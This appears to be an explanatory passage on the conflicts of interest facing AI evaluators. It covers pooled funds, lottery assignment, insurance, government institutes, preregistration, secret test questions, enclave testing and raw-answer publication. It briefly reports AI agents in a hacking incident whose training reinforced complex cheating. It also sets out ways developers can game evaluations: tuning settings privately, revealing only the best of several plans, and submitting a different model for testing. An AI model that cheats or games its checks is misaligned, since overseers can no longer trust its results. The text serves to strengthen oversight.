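The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each change separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some repeat checks. Without the checks, an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would have a reason to guess.

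Two findings offer clues about the separate effects of accuracy pay and repeat checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump in the comparison group. But every auditor in the new system went onto accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories outside the new system after a surprise check there, which suggests that repeat checks have an effect even without the other changes.

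More inspection doesn't seem to be enough by itself. A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

The evidence therefore supports the whole package but not a lottery alone. It also mainly concerns deliberate distortion, since an auditor who invents a reading knows that nobody measured it. Unintended bias may be harder to remove. In the company-valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents stayed biased despite flat fees and a bonus for accuracy. A common pool might still help a little by giving the auditor a different client. The accountants in Moore's research approved fewer accounts when told that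 an outside investor had hired them.

### A draw for AI evaluators

A similar scheme for AI would need money, secure access to the models, a body to run the draw, and evaluators competent enough to enter it. Money is probably the easiest of these to get. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies spending \$19 billion to \$100 billion a year, that comes to roughly \$10 million to \$50 million each.

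An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications, and stop an assessor from working with one company indefinitely. The proposal doesn't require a lottery, but the fund could easily hold one.

The companies would still have some leverage over a voluntary fund. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. That is much better than an auditor losing its only client, but it might be enough to make the fund's managers cautious. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Whoever sets up the fund may also write the rules on who can enter the draw, and those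 rules affect every later result.

Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). For now, AVERI takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of a \$1 million evaluation might add \$200,000 to the cost. This would work well for the software-writing model's 500 problems, because the second evaluator could rerun 100 of them under the same settings. It would work less well for judging whether a company's safety plan is adequate, because two careful evaluators may honestly disagree. Paying them more for agreeing would encourage each to guess what the other will say.

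The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 audit firms served the 473 factories, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Far fewer organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and many of them have ties to the AI companies. Recusals shrink the pool from which evaluators are drawn. Suppose there are twelve qualified evaluators and one company to assess.

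| Evaluators ruled out | Number left |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Four whose senior staff used to work for the company or own its shares | 8 |
| Three that sell it other services or rely on its free computing | 5 |
| One that has assessed it for the maximum number of years | 4 |
| Two that are busy assessing other companies | 2 |

The draw is now a coin toss. The company can't choose the winner, but it can build a good relationship with both candidates.

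A company can also abuse a right to object more easily when the pool of evaluators is small. Suppose half of the evaluators are lenient, and the company may reject two for alleged conflicts of interest before one is chosen at random. If there are twelve evaluators, rejecting two strict ones gives the company a 60% chance of getting a lenient one. If there are four, it is certain to get a lenient one. An outside body should therefore rule on objections, especially when few evaluators are left.

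Looser recusal rules would enlarge the pool of eligible people but let in some with conflicts of interest. It might be better to let specialists with a conflict explain technical points to the team without voting on its conclusions. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges never audited the factories they checked. Universities or foreign government institutes could play a similar role in AI if companies gave them access.

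A large draw prevents an evaluator from winning next year's work by pleasing the company, but the evaluator's employees may still hope for jobs there, which gives them a stake in the result. Koivula and Tlaie list later employment among the threats to independence, along with shares that former company employees can't yet sell. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would reduce this temptation but make recruiting harder.

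### Access on the company's terms

A company that can't choose its evaluator may still control what the evaluator sees. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. By November, Kalkar and colleagues had described tensions over what the evaluators could publish.

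*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses terms that such an arrangement might include. The company could require evaluators to use its own devices, log their activity, limit their sessions and forbid them to take copies away. Each of these has good security reasons, but together they could also let the company see which problem an evaluator is investigating and keep the evidence if there is a dispute. The paper recognises that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. One option it mentions is escrow, in which an outside party holds the notes under agreed rules.

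An agreement on scope can also exclude the question most awkward for the company. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research notes that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to address it. OpenAI reported in its own account, published the same day, that training had reinforced a pattern of complex cheating. Even if the investigators were entirely honest about the questions they examined, readers have to take OpenAI's word on how the behaviour arose.

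Evaluators have tried to set common terms for themselves. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, which Dave and colleagues summarise as covering access to models, contingent payment and recusal. A shared standard is useful because an evaluator acting alone may lose the job if it insists on better access. Evaluators who adopt the standard lose little except the work they have to turn down. But it works only if companies can't easily hire someone who hasn't adopted it.

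A rule on contingent payment can forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but while the company chooses the scorer, the rule can't easily remove the incentive to report favourably to improve the chance of renewal.

Recusal depends on people knowing about the conflict. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out important facts such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Publishing these facts takes little effort and makes recusal rules enforceable, but the coin-jar experiments give reason to doubt that disclosure alone will make a scorer more honest.

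Evaluators whom no company has invited need a different kind of protection. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. That work proposes a "safe harbour", a promise that companies won't punish research done in good faith. This would reduce a critic's stake in staying on good terms with the company, but it wouldn't fund the research or give access to confidential records.

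### Insurers that risk their own money

Insurance instead gives the scorer a new stake that should reward accuracy. The Institute for Law and AI favours requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that the body assessing the risk stakes its own capital on the assessment.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing harm for which its developer would owe \$1 billion. The fair annual premium, ignoring the insurer's running costs, is \$10 million. An insurer that generously puts the chance at 0.5% will charge \$5 million and lose \$5 million a year on average, while a verifier that makes the same mistake still collects its usual fee.

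Combining inspection with insurance has an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer that covers thousands of similar boilers can learn from the ones that fail. AI is harder to insure because, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge, one failure could be systemic and global.

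An insurer could also be wrong for a long time without finding out. Suppose it believes the chance of disaster is 0.5% a year when the true chance is 1%. It would still have an 82% chance of going twenty years without a claim, compared with 90% if it were right, so it would learn very little from twenty claim-free years.

The insurer's stake is also limited to its capital. An insurer with \$200 million can't fully pay a \$1 billion claim, so a 1% annual chance of such a claim costs it an average of only \$2 million a year. It could make money by charging \$3 million, even though the fair premium is \$10 million. Regulators could require more capital or make insurers share the risk with larger firms, but both would raise premiums. If nobody would cover the largest losses, a strict insurance requirement could amount to a ban.

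Other conflicts would remain:

- An insurer that wants one of the few large developers as a client has a reason to be lenient, especially if its managers collect bonuses long before any claim arrives.
- An insurer with little competition can gain by overstating the risk, since that justifies a higher premium.
- After an accident, the insurer saves money if the harm falls outside the policy, so it has a stake in the settlement.

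Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can make the developer pay for. If courts would hold the developer responsible for only a tenth of the damage, the premium will reflect only that tenth. Koivula and Tlaie therefore consider strong liability laws necessary for any such scheme. Even then, an insurer's estimate helps outside readers only if the insurer publishes it or they can infer it from the premium.

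### Government institutes

Government institutes cut the payment link completely, at taxpayers' expense, but they depend on politicians instead.

The American institute shows how quickly political priorities can change. In June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would turn the AI Safety Institute into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Abdu and Jacobs, *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*). The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

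None of this shows that an official changed a score, but a government that wants to promote its AI industry can influence results by deciding what its institute tests. A report on how well models write software might be accurate, but producing it could leave no staff free to examine a more dangerous ability.

International cooperation provides some protection, since a minister in one country can't easily stop an institute in another from running the same test. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced that the network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Japan, had agreed on a list of practices and open questions for automated tests. Common methods make it easier to tell whether two countries disagree about a model or have tested it differently. Each institute still needs the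 company's cooperation unless the law requires access.

NIST, the American standards agency that houses the renamed center, has long tested products it doesn't sell. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe its Face Recognition Vendor Test in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* NIST tests all companies' software on the same data, publishes detailed results and often keeps the data secret even after the test. Governments also have a stake because they use face recognition themselves, but buyers generally gain from accurate scores. A government already committed to one supplier would be less neutral.

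### Plans registered in advance

The remaining measures limit some of the scorer's choices without removing its stake. Advance registration is the easiest to adopt. Before testing the software-writing model, the company would file a plan listing the problems, settings, number of tries and scoring method.

It matters who holds the plan for a preregistered test. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when AI models can safely stop reasoning early, calls its tests preregistered. It explains that the researchers fixed the plan in their own project files and recorded its hash, but did not deposit it with an outside registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The researchers also promised to report failures, and they reported that no rule had met their most cautious standard.

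A hash proves that a plan was written before the tests only if someone else saw the hash before then. Even so, a company could hash ten plans and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. An outside registry with a public list of hashes would show that the company had submitted nine others.

Registration can't stop a company from running the 500 problems privately, finding the settings that give 82%, and then registering those settings as its plan. The company can also register a test that suits its model from the start. A registry limits only the choices a company makes after it registers its plan, and a company with access to the questions can make most of its choices before then.

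### Hidden questions in outside hands

Secret questions prevent rehearsal, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose owner keeps the questions private but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

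A scorer can also hide how much each part of a test counts. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and safety, and each unit adds one point in the area it goes to. If coding counts for 80% of the score, putting everything into coding earns 8 points and an even split earns 5. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether coding counts for 80% or 20%. Putting everything into coding earns either 8 or 2, for an average of 5, while an even split earns 5 for certain. A developer that dislikes risk will choose the even split.

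This is a simple case of a result that Truong and colleagues take from research on incentive contracts. It helps only if the toss is real, because a scorer that could pick the weights after seeing the results would gain an easy way to favour a customer.

Secrecy can also make scores less useful. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks, and compared public tests with tests that hid their questions and weights. Hiding the questions and weights narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation uses many invented settings, so it shows how secrecy could backfire but not how often it would.

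In August 2026, AVERI and Google published a method for testing a commercial model without showing its maker the questions. AVERI had used it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The test used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. MINT Research describes roughly the following steps:

1. Google supplies the code that runs the model, and AVERI supplies the code for its test.
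2. Each side checks the other's code. Either may hide trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only approved operations that have no way to send data out.
3. The code runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The hardware produces evidence that the enclave is running the approved code.
4. The model and the questions enter the enclave in encrypted form.
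5. AVERI alone decrypts and marks the answers.

Google never sees the questions, and AVERI never gets a copy of the model. The arrangement adds less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense comes from legal agreements and checking code.

The first trial fell short of the full design. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. AVERI took no payment for the work.

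Google received a confidential report, and the public got no score. The method keeps the company from seeing the questions, but the parties need a separate agreement on who may publish the results. Somebody also has to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Otherwise a company could submit a different version for testing, as Meta did with Llama 4.

### Publishing the raw answers

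Publishing the model's answer to every question, and the mark it received, lets outsiders check the marking. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 410 of 500 problems (82%), but 25 of those solutions are wrong, so the true score is 77%. A critic who rechecks 50 randomly chosen problems has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 25. If the company publishes only the percentage, the critic has to repeat the whole test.

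Researchers have pressed for this kind of detail for years. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that the field needs results for each question and not just totals. It also reports that Evals-Consensus, a group, has issued guidance on how to build, document and report evaluations. The group used a public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the other experts' answers. Seeking agreement in this way can win guidance broad support, but it may also mean dropping the rules that AI companies and auditors most disagree about.

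Raw answers are most useful when the scorer also explains the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state why they developed an evaluation and in which contexts its results apply. Readers can then see whether a company has based a broad claim on a narrow result.

Openness creates two main problems. The scorer has to keep replacing published questions, and some answers are dangerous to publish, for instance if they explain how to make a weapon. Participants in a discussion reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that openness about methods could help others reproduce worrying abilities. Where these problems arise, the scorer could give the full record to a second evaluator in confidence, or publish old questions once it has replaced them.

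Checking the raw answers from one run can't show whether the company threw away others. An outsider might confirm all 410 solutions without learning that nine earlier runs had scored lower. An outside evaluator that held the questions and ran the test itself would know how many runs there had been, and could disclose the number if its contract allowed.
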